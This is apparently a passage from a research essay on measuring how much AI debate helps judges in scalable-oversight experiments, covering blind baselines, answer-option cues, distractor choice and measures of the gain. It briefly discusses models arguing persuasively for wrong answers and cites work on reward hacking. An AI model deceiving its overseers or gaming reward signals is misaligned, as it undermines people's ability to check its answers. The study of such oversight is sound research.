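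Such knowledge can also mislead. Michael and colleagues found that in 29 percent of the wrong verdicts in their human debates, the debater with the wrong answer had exploited a false intuition held by the judge. Khan and colleagues, who used AI debaters and their own list of errors, attributed only 5 percent of wrong verdicts to intuition or prior belief.

Experimenters can test whether the judge knows the answer by removing the options, having the judge write its own answer, and comparing that answer with the key. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) proposes this procedure for measuring what models can do in general, with a second model making the comparison. In one of the paper's examples, DeepSeek v3 picks the right option on a multiple-choice question but gives a wrong answer when it sees the question without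 the options.

They also measured how far the two formats disagree, using hard mathematics problems and a small Qwen model. The agreement between multiple-choice marks and the true marks was only 0.26, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. In 85 percent of the disagreements, the model got credit for a question it could not answer without the options.

The test is stricter than it needs to be, because a judge may know enough to reject a wrong answer without being able to produce the right one. A low score without options therefore doesn't rule out useful knowledge. A judge who passes when the story is hidden may have seen it before. For example, a judge who says, without seeing the options, that Orla refuses to land because she thinks the call is a recording very likely already knows the story.

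### Memory from training

A model may have memorized the story, or it may have memorized the dataset, including the questions and the answer key. It could have learned which answer goes with a question without retaining any of the plot.

Experimenters can separate memory of the dataset from memory of the story by writing new questions. If the new questions are about the old stories, only memory of the story still helps. If they are about stories that appeared after the judge's training ended, neither kind of memory helps. The drop in the blind score from the old material to the new then estimates how much memory contributed, if the new questions are as hard to guess as the old ones. That is difficult to arrange because different writers have different habits. With human judges, experimenters can ask who has read the story.

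The blind score can serve as a check on memory, as it did for Khan and colleagues. A score near 50 percent across many questions makes it unlikely that the judge remembers much of use. But a high score doesn't establish that the judge remembers anything useful, because knowledge, wording or a good guess about the writer could also have produced it.

### Cues in the wording of the options

A judge can sometimes recognize a correct answer from how it is written. For example, a question writer may phrase the right answer more carefully than the wrong ones, making it longer or more exact. To test for such cues, experimenters can hide both the question and the text and show the judge only the options. Any accuracy above chance must then come from the options themselves.

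The idea goes back to research on natural language inference, a task in which a model decides whether a premise supports a hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. In 2018, Poliak and colleagues studied models that saw only the hypothesis, and Gururangan and colleagues studied the traces that dataset construction leaves in such data. The wording of a hypothesis can give away the answer, even though the answer is supposed to depend on the premise. For example, if the people who wrote the false hypotheses often added a word like "not", a model can learn to treat that word as a sign of contradiction.

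A blind judge in a hidden-text study is much like a hypothesis-only model. The judge sees the answers, which act as hypotheses, but not the story, which acts as the premise. It has slightly more information than the model because it also sees the question.

Later work moved to multiple-choice questions. In 2024, Balepur and others showed four open-weight models the options without the question, and the models still beat chance. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) repeated the test with twelve stronger models on school science, college subjects and graduate subjects. All twelve scored well above chance. GPT-5 did best on the school science benchmark, ARC, where it picked the right option 55.7 percent of the time.

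Chandak and colleagues trained a model to pick the correct answer without ever seeing the question, instead of just prompting one. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on the options and correct answers from one part of a benchmark and tested it on another part.

These benchmarks have different numbers of options, so the raw scores are hard to compare. The correction for lucky guesses can be extended to any chance score *c*:

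*k* = (*a* − *c*)/(1 − *c*),

which gives 2*a* − 1 when *c* is one half. The last column of the table applies it.

| Benchmark | Model that saw only the options | Chance | Accuracy | *k* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | GPT-5, prompted | about 25% | 55.7% | 0.41 |
| TruthfulQA v2 (common falsehoods) | Qwen3-4B, trained | 50% | 83% | 0.66 |
| MMLU (college subjects) | Qwen3-4B, trained | 25% | 39% | 0.19 |
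| MMLU-Pro (harder version of MMLU) | Qwen3-4B, trained | 10% | 41% | 0.34 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen3-4B, prompted | 10% | 23% | 0.14 |
| SuperGPQA (graduate subjects) | Qwen3-4B, trained | 10% | 34% | 0.27 |

TruthfulQA v2 is the only two-option test in the table, and it has the highest *k*. The original multiple-choice version had more wrong answers per question, and Turner and Kurzeja showed that a model could often find the correct answer by looking for the odd one out. The maintainers then cut the options to one right and one wrong, so that neither could be the odd one out. The trained model still reached 83 percent. Chandak and colleagues remark that having fewer options may even make it easier to tell right from wrong.

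Kenton and colleagues used an earlier form of TruthfulQA, so a judge who had picked up the pattern could do well on their questions without knowing the facts. However, their judges had no training on the task, and training can make a large difference. In the two MMLU-Pro rows, the same model went from 23 to 41 percent after learning what correct answers in that benchmark look like.

In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, by contrast, training did not raise the blind judge's score on new questions. This is mild evidence that QuALITY's options contain few cues that a judge could learn to use through training.

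Who wrote the wrong answers seems to matter. GPT-4-Turbo wrote extra distractors for MMLU-Pro, which raised the number of options from four to ten. Chance accuracy fell from 25 to 10 percent, yet the trained model did slightly better than on MMLU. It reached 61 percent on a version of MMLU for which a language model had written the questions and all the options. Chandak and colleagues suspect that model-written options are making the problem worse across the field. People wrote QuALITY's distractors, but experimenters who build new oversight tasks may well be tempted to have a model write them.

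Kenton and colleagues created some of their wrong answers mechanically. For PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles, they took a correct chain of reasoning and swapped "is" and "is not" throughout. A judge is supposed to reject the result because it doesn't follow from the premises, but it might also do so because the altered text reads oddly. Hiding the premises would test whether the judge can spot the wrong answer from its wording alone.

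A milder version of the options-only test checks whether the same answers recur. In *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026), a baseline that ignores the question picks whichever option was most often correct in the training data. It scored 28.09 percent on 3,842 questions, with a margin of error of about 1.6 points. If every question has four options, that is a small but real advantage over chance.

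The same paper describes a control that suits oversight studies well because it keeps the format of the item. The experimenters pair each question with another question's options. Accuracy should then fall to chance if the judge relies on the question, but stay the same if the judge relies on how the options look.

A judge that sees the question may ignore cues in the options that it would otherwise rely on, so the options-only score can't be subtracted from the blind score. If a judge gets 60 percent from the options alone and 70 percent when it also sees the question, we can't conclude that wording accounts for 10 of the 20 points above chance. The options-only score also depends on the judge. A score near chance shows only that this judge found no cues, and another prompt or a better classifier might find some.

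### Do models without the question just exploit flaws?

Picking the right answer from the options alone sometimes takes real ability, even though it looks like a fault in the test. Balepur and colleagues read 180 explanations that three models wrote for their answers, both right and wrong, when given ARC options without the question. Some relied on shallow cues, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, a model recalled facts, ruled out options that were false in themselves, noticed what the options had in common, or tried to work out what the question must have been.

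When a model guessed the hidden question and got the answer right, its guess matched the meaning of the real question 83 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent when it got the answer wrong. On MMLU, the figures were 77 and 13 percent. Shallow cues were more common in explanations that led to wrong answers.

A model's explanation may not reflect how it actually reached its answer. Balepur and colleagues checked this in three ways. In one, they planted an obvious cue in the options, such as a duplicate, and found that the explanations mentioned it. The researchers treat the explanations as soft evidence, which seems about right.

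In one of their cases, the question was which object would best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat, and the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, a Gemini model chose the car engine, the correct answer, because the other three belong in a kitchen. The researchers removed this cue by replacing the engine with a gas stove, which is also correct, and the model then chose the glass bottle.

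*From Small to Large* (2026) directly tests whether models can guess hidden questions. Twelve current models saw only the four answer options from medical exam questions and had to reconstruct each question. The strongest model recovered about 25 percent of the questions. It could have remembered them, if the exams were in its training data, or used medical reasoning, since four drug names narrow down the possible diseases considerably. The reconstruction rates closely followed the models' ordinary scores, but this doesn't show which explanation is right, because an easy question is easier both to answer and to reconstruct.

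An exact match in wording would be clearer evidence of memorization. Balepur and colleagues found no exact matches among their models' guesses, but they don't rule out leakage, and a model can paraphrase memorized text.

The medical study also compared larger and smaller models from the same providers. The smaller models trailed by an average of 10.1 points with the options visible and 13.4 points without them, so the weaker models depended more on the options. The judge is the weaker model in most oversight experiments, which is a reason to expect that options, and any cues in them, matter more for judges than for debaters.

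### What the question writer had in mind

Michael and colleagues asked judges to pick the answer that the question writer had marked as correct, and explained to everyone how the questions came about. When a question is arguable, contains a mistake or has the wrong answer in the key, they say, the debate becomes a judgment about what the writer had in mind and what mistakes the writer might have made. They suspect that debaters, too, could sometimes tell which answer the writer intended, even when the debaters thought it was wrong.

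A blind judge can reason in the same way before anyone has argued. In a set of hard questions, the obvious guess about Orla's fuel looks like a trap. "She suspects the call is a recording" is also an odd thing to make up, so it sounds like a detail from the story. A judge who reasons this way may be fairly confident in A without knowing anything about Orla.

Unlike a cue in the wording, this requires the judge to read the question and think about why somebody asked it. It also differs from knowledge of the subject because the evidence concerns the test itself. It can fail when a careful writer takes distractors from other parts of the same story, because the wrong answer then sounds as much like a real detail as the right one.

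Experimenters can test for this kind of guessing by giving the same judge the same items under two descriptions. One says that paid writers produced the questions and tried to make them hard. The other says that each question came from a reader who was curious about the story. If the blind score is higher under the first description, the judge is using information about the writers. Equal scores don't rule this out, because the judge may recognise test questions without being told. A more direct check is to ask the judge which answer is more likely to be true in a story of this kind and which one a test writer would mark as correct, then look at the items where its replies differ.

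The question writer's intention matters most when a question is ambiguous. Kenton and colleagues examined twelve TruthfulQA debates in which their strongest judge had chosen wrongly. In six of them, the question could be read in more than one way, and the debater with the wrong answer had argued for a reading that supported it. A judge might have avoided several of these errors by considering what the writer of a truthfulness test probably wanted, without understanding the subject any better.

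This kind of skill wouldn't transfer to deployment, where there is no question writer whose intended answer the judge could infer. Michael and colleagues point out that when a user asks an AI system an ambiguous question, the right reading depends on that user's situation, values and reasons for asking. The debaters would have to know these things or find them out.

### Random and strongest distractors

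All four routes to blind success depend on the wrong answer as well as the right one. A judge who knows a little about the subject, or who tries to guess the writer's intentions, can reject an absurd wrong answer but not a subtle one. Experimenters who cut a four-option question to two options therefore influence the blind score when they choose which wrong answer to keep.

Kenton et al. mostly kept a random wrong answer, while Michael et al. and Khan et al. kept the one annotators had rated the best distractor.

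An invented case shows how much this can matter. Suppose the question about Orla originally had two more wrong answers: (C) she has never learned to land, and (D) she dislikes the colour of the moon. On questions like this one, a blind judge scores 50 percent when the strong distractor, B, stands beside the correct answer, and 90 percent when either of the weak ones does. If experimenters pick the distractor at random, each of the three appears a third of the time, and the expected blind score is

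(50 + 90 + 90)/3 ≈ 77 percent.

If the strongest distractor is always kept, the judge's accuracy is 50 percent. Both versions have the same judge, questions, correct answers and chance score, so the 27-point difference comes entirely from the rule for choosing distractors.

Neither figure is the judge's "real" blind score. A score of 50 percent against the strongest distractor means that the judge can't tell the right answer from the one wrong answer that people selected as hard to distinguish from it. The judge can still easily dismiss the other two wrong answers, so the score doesn't mean that it has no idea about the story.

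Keeping the best distractor does not guarantee a blind score near 50 percent either. Radhakrishnan's blind judge scored 67 percent, although the instructions in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describe the wrong option as the most plausible distractor. This may be because the people who rate distractors have read the text. They may choose an answer that would tempt someone who half remembers a scene, while a judge who hasn't read the text is tempted by a different one.

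In the invented case, suppose the annotators' favourite is B on 70 percent of the questions and one of the weak answers on the rest. The expected blind score is then

0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 90 = 62 percent,

even though the experimenters kept the top-rated distractor every time. These numbers are made up, but the effect is easy to check. Experimenters could run the blind judge against each of the three wrong answers and see how often the one it finds hardest is also the one that the annotators chose.

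Cutting a question to two options can also stop it from making sense. Khan and colleagues read every pair of answers in their human experiments and removed the questions this had affected, such as those with "all of the above" among the options.

### When the wrong answer is hard to defend

A weak distractor also affects the arguments, because somebody has to defend it. Khan and colleagues found that their debaters and consultants often conceded when they were assigned the wrong answer. On datasets such as MMLU, a model presenting a false solution would sometimes point out the error it had just introduced. The researchers attribute this to training that rewards honesty, and they tried and failed to stop it on those datasets by prompting.

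Using the best distractor as the wrong answer made concessions less common on QuALITY, because a model can usually find something in a long story to quote in support of it. In the Orla example, the opponent can quote the line about the fuel gauge. A debater who had to argue that Orla dislikes the colour of the moon would probably find nothing to quote, and might well concede.

Concessions raise the judge's accuracy without showing whether debate works. Khan and colleagues note that if a model concedes every time it has the wrong answer, the judge is right 100 percent of the time. But this depends on the model knowing which answer is wrong and being willing to admit it, and oversight is meant for cases where nobody can count on that. Khan and colleagues therefore advise researchers to tune debaters for how often they persuade the judge from both sides, not for the judge's accuracy, because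 a debater that concedes more will seem better when measured by accuracy.

Small design choices also change how often models concede. When Khan and colleagues reworded a minor part of the consultant's prompt, the consultant conceded on an additional 3 percent of all questions. This could raise accuracy by at most 3 points, and only if the judge would otherwise have got all of those questions wrong, but some studies report gains of only a few points. Debaters also conceded more often when a second model criticised their draft arguments before they revised them, because the critiques sometimes included requests for evidence that a debater defending the wrong answer could not supply.

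An advocate can also give away the right answer without conceding. In a study by Michael and colleagues, human judges with GPT-4 as their consultant were right 87 percent of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and 74 percent when it argued for the right one. The researchers suggest that a badly told lie is a strong signal, and that an honest consultant never gives the judge evidence as decisive. Human consultants lied better, and judges were right 60 percent of the time when one of them argued for the wrong answer. All these questions used the best available distractor, so even a well-chosen wrong answer can be defended badly.

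Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that honesty training may have hampered the models arguing for wrong answers in their experiments. They also found that debaters were often more persuasive when they had the correct answer, especially on tasks without a hidden text. This could be because the truth is easier to defend, as supporters of debate hope. It could also be because the wrong options on those tasks, which were mostly picked at random or generated by a mechanical procedure, were weak and the models were reluctant to argue for them. The persuasiveness scores are consistent with both explanations.

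Subtracting the blind score removes only part of the effect of weak distractors. The blind judge sees the same options, so its score reflects how plausible each one looks to someone who hasn't read the story. But a wrong answer that looks plausible to that judge can still be hard to defend for someone who has read the story.

Suppose two wrong answers look equally plausible from outside, so that a blind judge scores 60 percent against either. The story offers some support for one of them. Its advocate puts up a fight, and the judge scores 70 percent after the debate. The story offers nothing for the other. Its advocate concedes on half of the questions, where the judge is then always right, and fights on the other half, where the judge again scores 70 percent. The average is

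0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 70 = 85 percent.

Debate appears to add 10 points with one distractor and 25 with the other. The blind score is 60 percent in both cases, so subtracting it does not remove the 15-point difference.

A very weak distractor can instead make the gain look too small. When the blind judge already scores 90 percent, debate can't add more than 10 points, even if the advocate of the wrong answer concedes every time.

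## How much does debate add to the judge's unaided score?

In two studies that hid a text from the judge, debate added 6 to 28 percentage points to the blind score. When the judge can see everything the debaters see, debate has usually added little, and it has made some judges worse. These gains are hard to compare because they start from different blind scores.

### Three measures of the gain

Let *a* be the judge's accuracy after debate, *b* the blind score and *e* the full-information score. Researchers can then describe the gain in three ways:

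- The gain in points is *a* − *b*.
- The share of errors removed is (*a* − *b*)/(1 − *b*).
- The performance gap recovered is (*a* − *b*)/(*e* − *b*).

The invented judges from earlier scored 65 percent blind, 78 percent after debate and 90 percent with the full text. Debate raised their accuracy by 13 points, which removed 37 percent of their blind errors and closed 52 percent of the gap between their blind and full-text scores.

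The gain in percentage points is the easiest measure to understand, but it treats a rise in accuracy from 50 to 55 percent the same as a rise from 94 to 99 percent, even though the first removes one in ten of the judge's errors and the second removes five in six.

The share of errors removed allows for this, but it assumes that a judge could reach 100 percent. Some answer keys contain mistakes or arguable answers, and Michael and colleagues put the ceiling for their questions at about 92.5 percent. A judge who rose from 60 percent to that ceiling would have removed only 81 percent of the errors, despite doing as well as possible.

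The performance gap recovered uses *e* as the ceiling instead. Khan and colleagues took this measure from work by Burns and colleagues on training strong models with weak supervisors. The measure's weakness is that *e* depends on how well the judge reads. Suppose two judges both go from 50 to 70 percent with debate. Debate has recovered half of the gap for a judge who scores 90 percent with the full text, but 80 percent of it for a poorer reader who scores 75, even though both judges gained the same 20 points.

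Without a hidden text there is no *e*, but the debaters' own accuracy can give a rough idea of the ceiling. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, the debater model on its own correctly answered 84 percent of the text questions with nothing hidden and 71 percent of the questions with images.

All three measures are also net figures, so a debate that corrects 20 verdicts in 100 and turns 10 correct ones wrong gets the same result as one that corrects 10 and turns none wrong.

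### A low blind score: Khan and colleagues

Khan and colleagues report 75.6 percent accuracy for a language-model judge after debate, 48 percent for the blind judge and 92.5 percent for the judge with the story. The gain is

75.6 − 48 = 27.6 points.

Debate adds 27.6 points to the judge's blind score. This removes 53 percent of the errors (27.6/52) and recovers 62 percent of the gap (27.6/44.5). The gain over chance is nearly the same, 25.6 points, because the blind score is close to 50 percent.

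Khan and colleagues report recovering about 60 percent of the gap on their larger set of 400 questions. The three scores above may not all come from the same set. The blind score of 48 percent comes from the 94 verdicts on the 47-question set. The other two scores, 75.6 and 92.5 percent, don't match any whole number of correct verdicts out of 94 after rounding, but they do match 605 and 740 out of 800. If they come from the larger set, a recovery of 60 percent implies a blind score of about 50 percent there and a gain of about 25 points, which barely changes the conclusion.

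People judging the debates were right 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for the blind human judges. This gain of 28 points is almost the same as the model's, but it removes 70 percent of the blind human judges' errors. The share of the gap recovered is less certain, because the only *e* for people is the annotators' 89 percent, which is a lower bound. The share is 28/29, or 97 percent, with that figure, but only 70 percent if people with the story would have scored 100 percent. The 28-point gain is itself approximate because the blind score came from different questions.

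Much of the model judge's gain seems to have come from seeing parts of the story. Khan and colleagues ran debates in which the debaters could use only quotations, only arguments, or both. The judge did best with quotations alone and worst with arguments alone. Longer debates didn't help, and model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds. Kenton and colleagues infer that verified quotations contributed more to accuracy than the argument did, and that pointing out flaws in an opponent's case may bring no advantage on this dataset. This seems right for model judges. Debate did make them more accurate, but that is weak evidence that they can follow a dispute and work out who is right.

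Improvements to the judge can also inflate the apparent gain from debate. Khan and colleagues raised accuracy by 4 points by taking a majority vote over several GPT-4-Turbo verdicts on each debate. A study that adds voting to the debate condition should add it to the blind condition too, or *a* − *b* will include the effect of voting.

### A high blind score: Radhakrishnan

Radhakrishnan's *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* reports debate accuracy at three points during training, alongside a blind judge trained on the same questions.

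| Training steps | After debate | Blind | Gain over chance | Gain over blind | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% | 23.1 points | 5.9 points | 18% |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% | 24.7 points | 8.7 points | 26% |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% | 27.7 points | 10.7 points | 32% |

The final accuracy in Radhakrishnan's study was 77.7 percent, slightly higher than the 75.6 percent in Khan and colleagues' study. Debate therefore seems to have worked a little better in Radhakrishnan's study when measured from chance, but its gain over the blind score was less than half as large as in Khan and colleagues' study.

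Training raised the judge's accuracy with debate by 4.6 points while its accuracy without arguments stayed flat, so the judge probably got better at using arguments rather than at guessing answers. Better debaters probably don't explain the gain, because Radhakrishnan averaged each judge version's accuracy over the whole range of debaters and found no strong link between debater skill and judge accuracy.

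With 500 questions, the margin of error on the gain is 5 to 6 points if the two scores are treated as independent. The final gain of 10.7 points is well above that, while the gain before training is only just above it. The real margins are probably smaller because both judges answered the same questions.

### How easy questions dilute the gain

A high blind score can hide a strong effect, because debate can't improve the answer to a question that the judge would have got right anyway. Suppose a judge can solve 34 percent of the questions blind and guesses on the rest. Its blind score is

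0.34 + 0.66 × 0.50 = 67 percent,

the same as Radhakrishnan's blind judge. Now suppose debate leaves the solved questions alone and gives 76 percent accuracy on the others. The overall accuracy is

0.34 + 0.66 × 0.76 ≈ 84 percent.

The gain over the blind score is 17 points, but on the questions where the judge needed help it is 26.

In general, if the judge solves a share *s* of the questions blind and reaches accuracy *d* on the rest after debate, the gain is (1 − *s*)(*d* − ½). Adding easy questions raises *s* and shrinks the gain. In this model, easy questions don't affect the share of errors removed, which is 2*d* − 1. In the example, that share is 52 percent with or without the solved questions.

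Dilution explains some of the difference between the two QuALITY studies, but probably not all of it. If Radhakrishnan's blind judge knew 34 percent of the answers and guessed the rest, its final accuracy of 77.7 percent means that debate raised its accuracy on the guessed questions from 50 to about 66 percent. That 16-point gain is larger than the 10.7-point gain across all questions, but still well below Khan and colleagues' figure. The judges were also different models, and Radhakrishnan's debaters each wrote a single statement without seeing the other's.

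The model assumes that the judge never abandons an answer it already knew because of a debate. If the judge did so on a tenth of the questions whose answers it knew in the example, overall accuracy would be 81 percent and the gain 14 points. Like the correction for lucky guesses, the model fails for a judge who has only hunches, because the questions then don't divide into those the judge knew and those it needed help with.

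Dropping every question that the blind judge answered correctly overcorrects for the problem. The blind score on the remaining questions is then necessarily zero, so a coin toss would appear to add 50 points. It is safer to use one set of blind runs to choose the questions and a fresh set to measure *b*.

### When there is little room to improve

A high blind score also makes the gain hard to detect. Suppose *b* is 85 percent, *e* is 92 percent and the test has 128 questions, as each of Kenton and colleagues' tasks did. The gap is 7 points, or about nine questions, so a debate that closes half the gap changes the score by four or five questions.

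Such a result can't reach the usual 5 percent significance level, even under ideal conditions. If the judge answers the same questions with and without debate, and debate corrects five verdicts and spoils none, the *p*-value is 0.06. (This is the probability of a split at least that lopsided, in either direction, if debate were equally likely to correct or spoil each changed verdict.) To reach significance without spoiling any verdicts, debate would have to correct six, which is two thirds of the gap. In practice it will spoil some. Even if it recovers the entire gap by correcting 14 and spoiling five, the *p*-value is still 0.06.

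The performance gap recovered is especially unreliable here because small errors in *b*, the blind score, change both its numerator and its denominator. With *a* at 88.5 percent and *b* at 85 percent, debate recovers 50 percent of the gap. It would recover 12.5 percent if *b* were 88 percent, and 65 percent if *b* were 82 percent. The margin of error on a score of 85 percent with 128 questions is about 6 points, so either blind score could easily occur by chance.

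A study would need about 640 questions to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gain of 3.5 points, if debate changes one verdict in ten and both conditions use the same questions. Harder questions or a weaker judge would also make a gain easier to detect, by leaving more errors for debate to correct.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) compares training runs in which the judge read one argument, an argument and a reply, or an argument, a reply and a rebuttal. Preliminary experiments with the standard judge found no benefit from the rebuttal, because the judge was already staying accurate without it. With a weaker judge that could not solve the problems alone, each extra turn, including the rebuttal, helped the judge stay accurate during training and improved the trained model's own accuracy.

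### Debate compared with direct answering

Kenton and colleagues made the broadest comparison between debate and a judge's unaided answers. Gemini Pro 1.5 played both debaters on all nine of their tasks. For each judge and type of task, they tested for significance at the 5 percent level with a permutation test, shuffling the protocol labels many times and counting how often chance alone produced a difference as large as the one observed.

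| Judge | Hidden text (three tasks) | No hidden text (five tasks) | Images (one task) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Debate no better | Direct answering better | Not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | Debate better | Debate better (*p* = 0.037) | Not tested |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Debate better | No significant difference (*p* = 0.1) | Not tested |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Debate better | Direct answering better | No significant difference (*p* = 0.11) |

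When judges couldn't read the text, all of them except Gemma 7B, the weakest, were more accurate with debate than when answering directly. But every judge was more accurate when it could read the text itself than it was with debate.

On tasks without a hidden text, two of the four judges did worse after debate than they did unaided. Kenton and colleagues think Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from the arguments. They also set aside Gemini Pro 1.5, because on these tasks it was judging copies of itself and had no stronger model to learn from. They consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 the most informative judges, and debate helped these two only slightly or not at all. Khan and colleagues had earlier found no benefit on tasks without a hidden text, but the judges in those tests were all the same model as the debaters.

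The only significant gain without a hidden text is no longer significant after a simple correction for the five comparisons in the last two columns, which multiplies its *p*-value of 0.037 by five, to about 0.19. But a *p*-value of 0.1 or 0.11 doesn't show that debate has no effect. The task with images had only 128 questions, and the margin of error on a difference between two scores near 65 percent would be about 12 points if they were independent, so a useful gain could easily go undetected.

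The averages over several tasks may also hide differences between them. The group of tasks without a hidden text includes both school mathematics and GPQA's very hard science questions, so the judges probably had much more room to improve on some tasks than on others. Computing the share of errors removed for each task would help to show whether a small gain means that debate helped little or that the judges had few errors to correct.

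### Are models simply better at answering than at judging?

Kenton and colleagues suspect that ordinary training favours direct answering. Developers usually choose fine-tuning methods by their scores on question-answering benchmarks. Users also ask questions and expect answers, so the training data probably contains many more questions than debates. A judge may therefore be more skilled at answering directly, which determines *b*, than at judging debates, which determines *a*.

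Their analysis of mistakes fits this explanation. They read 12 debates about PrOntoQA logic puzzles in which Gemini Pro 1.5 had picked the wrong answer. In 11 of them the judge had made a logical error, often even though the debater with the right answer had already identified the flaw in the other side's case. But a judge that is simply bad at logic would make the same mistakes, so this doesn't establish that training is the cause.

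Kenton and colleagues propose fine-tuning judges on debates and running studies with human judges. The fine-tuning test needs the same control as Radhakrishnan's study, a second judge trained without the arguments. If training on debates widened the gap between the two judges on new questions with no hidden text, that would support the explanation that judges lacked practice at judging debates. Equal improvement in both judges would count against it.

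In Radhakrishnan's study the gap widened, but the passages were hidden from the judge. Khan and colleagues also improved GPT-3.5-Turbo's judging on QuALITY by fine-tuning it to predict the correct answer, using 569 examples from Michael and colleagues' human debates. Training it to imitate the human judges' reasoning made its judging worse. So training can help a judge use evidence from a text it can't see, but it is still unclear whether training also helps a judge check an argument about a problem it can see.

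An easier test is to show the judge a few worked examples, but the results conflict. Khan and colleagues raised GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy by up to 6 points by showing it two to four judged debates. Kenton and colleagues found no significant improvement from six. If the judge's only problem were unfamiliarity with the format, six examples should have helped at least a little.

Another explanation is that the debaters weren't capable enough to help the judge. Elasky and colleagues, whose judges accept or reject a single solution, found that debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, prove under simplified assumptions that advice can't be guaranteed to help a judge unless at least one adviser is more capable than the judge. This would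 explain why Gemini Pro 1.5 gained nothing from copies of itself, but it can't explain the results for Gemma 7B, which did worse despite having much stronger debaters.

### Scores from 2025 and 2026

In more recent studies, the same judge often answers before and after the debate, and the first answer serves as the blind score. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro and colleagues showed judges a true and a false statement about a little-known technology, such as mirror life. The judges picked one, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and picked again. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words, and there was no hidden text.

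| Judge | Before | After | Gain (points) | Errors removed | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | 16.3 | 28% | 0.028 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 5.6 | 37% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 3.0 | 43% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | −0.5 | None | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | −1.5 | None | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | −6.3 | None | 0.068 |
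| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | −24.8 | None | below 0.01 |

The three judges that improved rank in opposite orders by points gained and by share of errors removed. People gained the most points but removed the smallest share of their errors. Gemini 3 Flash gained only 3 points but removed the largest share, though it made so few errors unaided that the result isn't significant. The evidence for GPT-5.2 is weaker than its *p*-value suggests, because the 200 debates covered only 100 pairs of statements, each with the arguments in both orders.

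The contrast between people and models in the paper's title therefore needs some qualification. Most of the models had little room to improve, which could explain their small gains but not the losses. Gemma-3-4B fell from a fairly good score to about chance, so reading the debate seems to have erased the benefit of any prior knowledge.

People's starting score, 41.3 percent, was also unusually low. Carro and colleagues arranged for about half of them to begin with a false general belief about the technology, which made the false statement more attractive. These judges would have gained almost 9 points if the debate had merely made them abandon their beliefs and guess. Their final score of 57.6 percent, or 53 correct answers from 92 people, isn't clearly above chance. Debate improved their accuracy, but the result is only weak evidence that it helped them identify the true statement.

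In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19, and their accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent after debate, a gain of 6.9 points that removed about 19 percent of the errors. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) includes a separate blind condition, in which GPT-4o-mini judges 100 school mathematics problems, each with a plausible, artificially generated wrong answer. If the judge can already do most of the arithmetic, debate has little room to help, and a small gain would be hard to detect with 100 questions.

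A no-argument score is a useful baseline only if the judge chooses from the same options with and without debate. Jiang and colleagues tested debate on hard science and general-knowledge questions that exactly one of two expert models had answered correctly. Their judges averaged 19.6 percent unaided and 49.2 percent with debate. This apparent gain of almost 30 points is larger than Khan and colleagues'.

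The unaided judges, however, appear to have chosen among all the original options, four in GPQA and often ten in SuperGPQA. The debate narrowed the choice to the two experts' answers, one of them correct, so a coin toss would score 50 percent. After debate, the judge scored below 50 percent in seven of the 12 combinations of experts, judge and dataset. Always following the expert who was right more often would have scored 64.6 percent on average. Almost the whole gain could therefore have come from the shorter list of answers. To measure what the arguments added, the experimenters would need to give the unaided judge only the question and the same two answers.

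## Why can debate beat consultancy without informing the judge?

Debate can beat assigned consultancy without informing the judge because consultancy can make the judge less accurate than it would be alone. The consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who tends to believe whoever is speaking gives up some correct opinions. In a debate, the two speakers argue for opposite answers, so the same judge may fall back on its own opinion.

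### What trusting the consultant costs

Let *h* be the share of questions on which the judge accepts the consultant's answer when that answer is right, and *f* the share on which the judge accepts it when it is wrong. With a wrong consultant, the judge is correct only when it refuses. Each case makes up half of the trials, so the judge's accuracy is

*a* = *h*/2 + (1 − *f*)/2 = ½ + (*h* − *f*)/2.

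If the judge follows the consultant equally often whether the consultant is right or wrong, then *h* = *f* and accuracy is 50 percent, however trusting the judge is. A judge who accepts nine answers in ten is correct 90 percent of the time when the consultant is right and 10 percent when the consultant is wrong, which averages 50 percent. A judge who accepts two in ten is correct 20 and 80 percent of the time, which also averages 50 percent.

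Now suppose the judge follows the consultant on a share *t* of the questions and answers the rest as if blind, with accuracy *b*. Following is correct half the time, so

*a* = *t*/2 + (1 − *t*)*b*.

A judge with a blind score of 67 percent, like the one in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, who follows the consultant on half of the questions gets

0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.67 = 58.5 percent.

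If that judge read a debate and answered as it would have without one, it would score 67 percent. Debate would beat consultancy by 8.5 points, and a reader who saw only that comparison would probably credit the debaters' arguments.

In general, the uninformative debate beats consultancy by *t*(*b* − ½), which is positive only if the judge sometimes defers to the consultant and has a blind score above 50 percent. If the blind score is exactly 50 percent, deferring doesn't lower the judge's accuracy.

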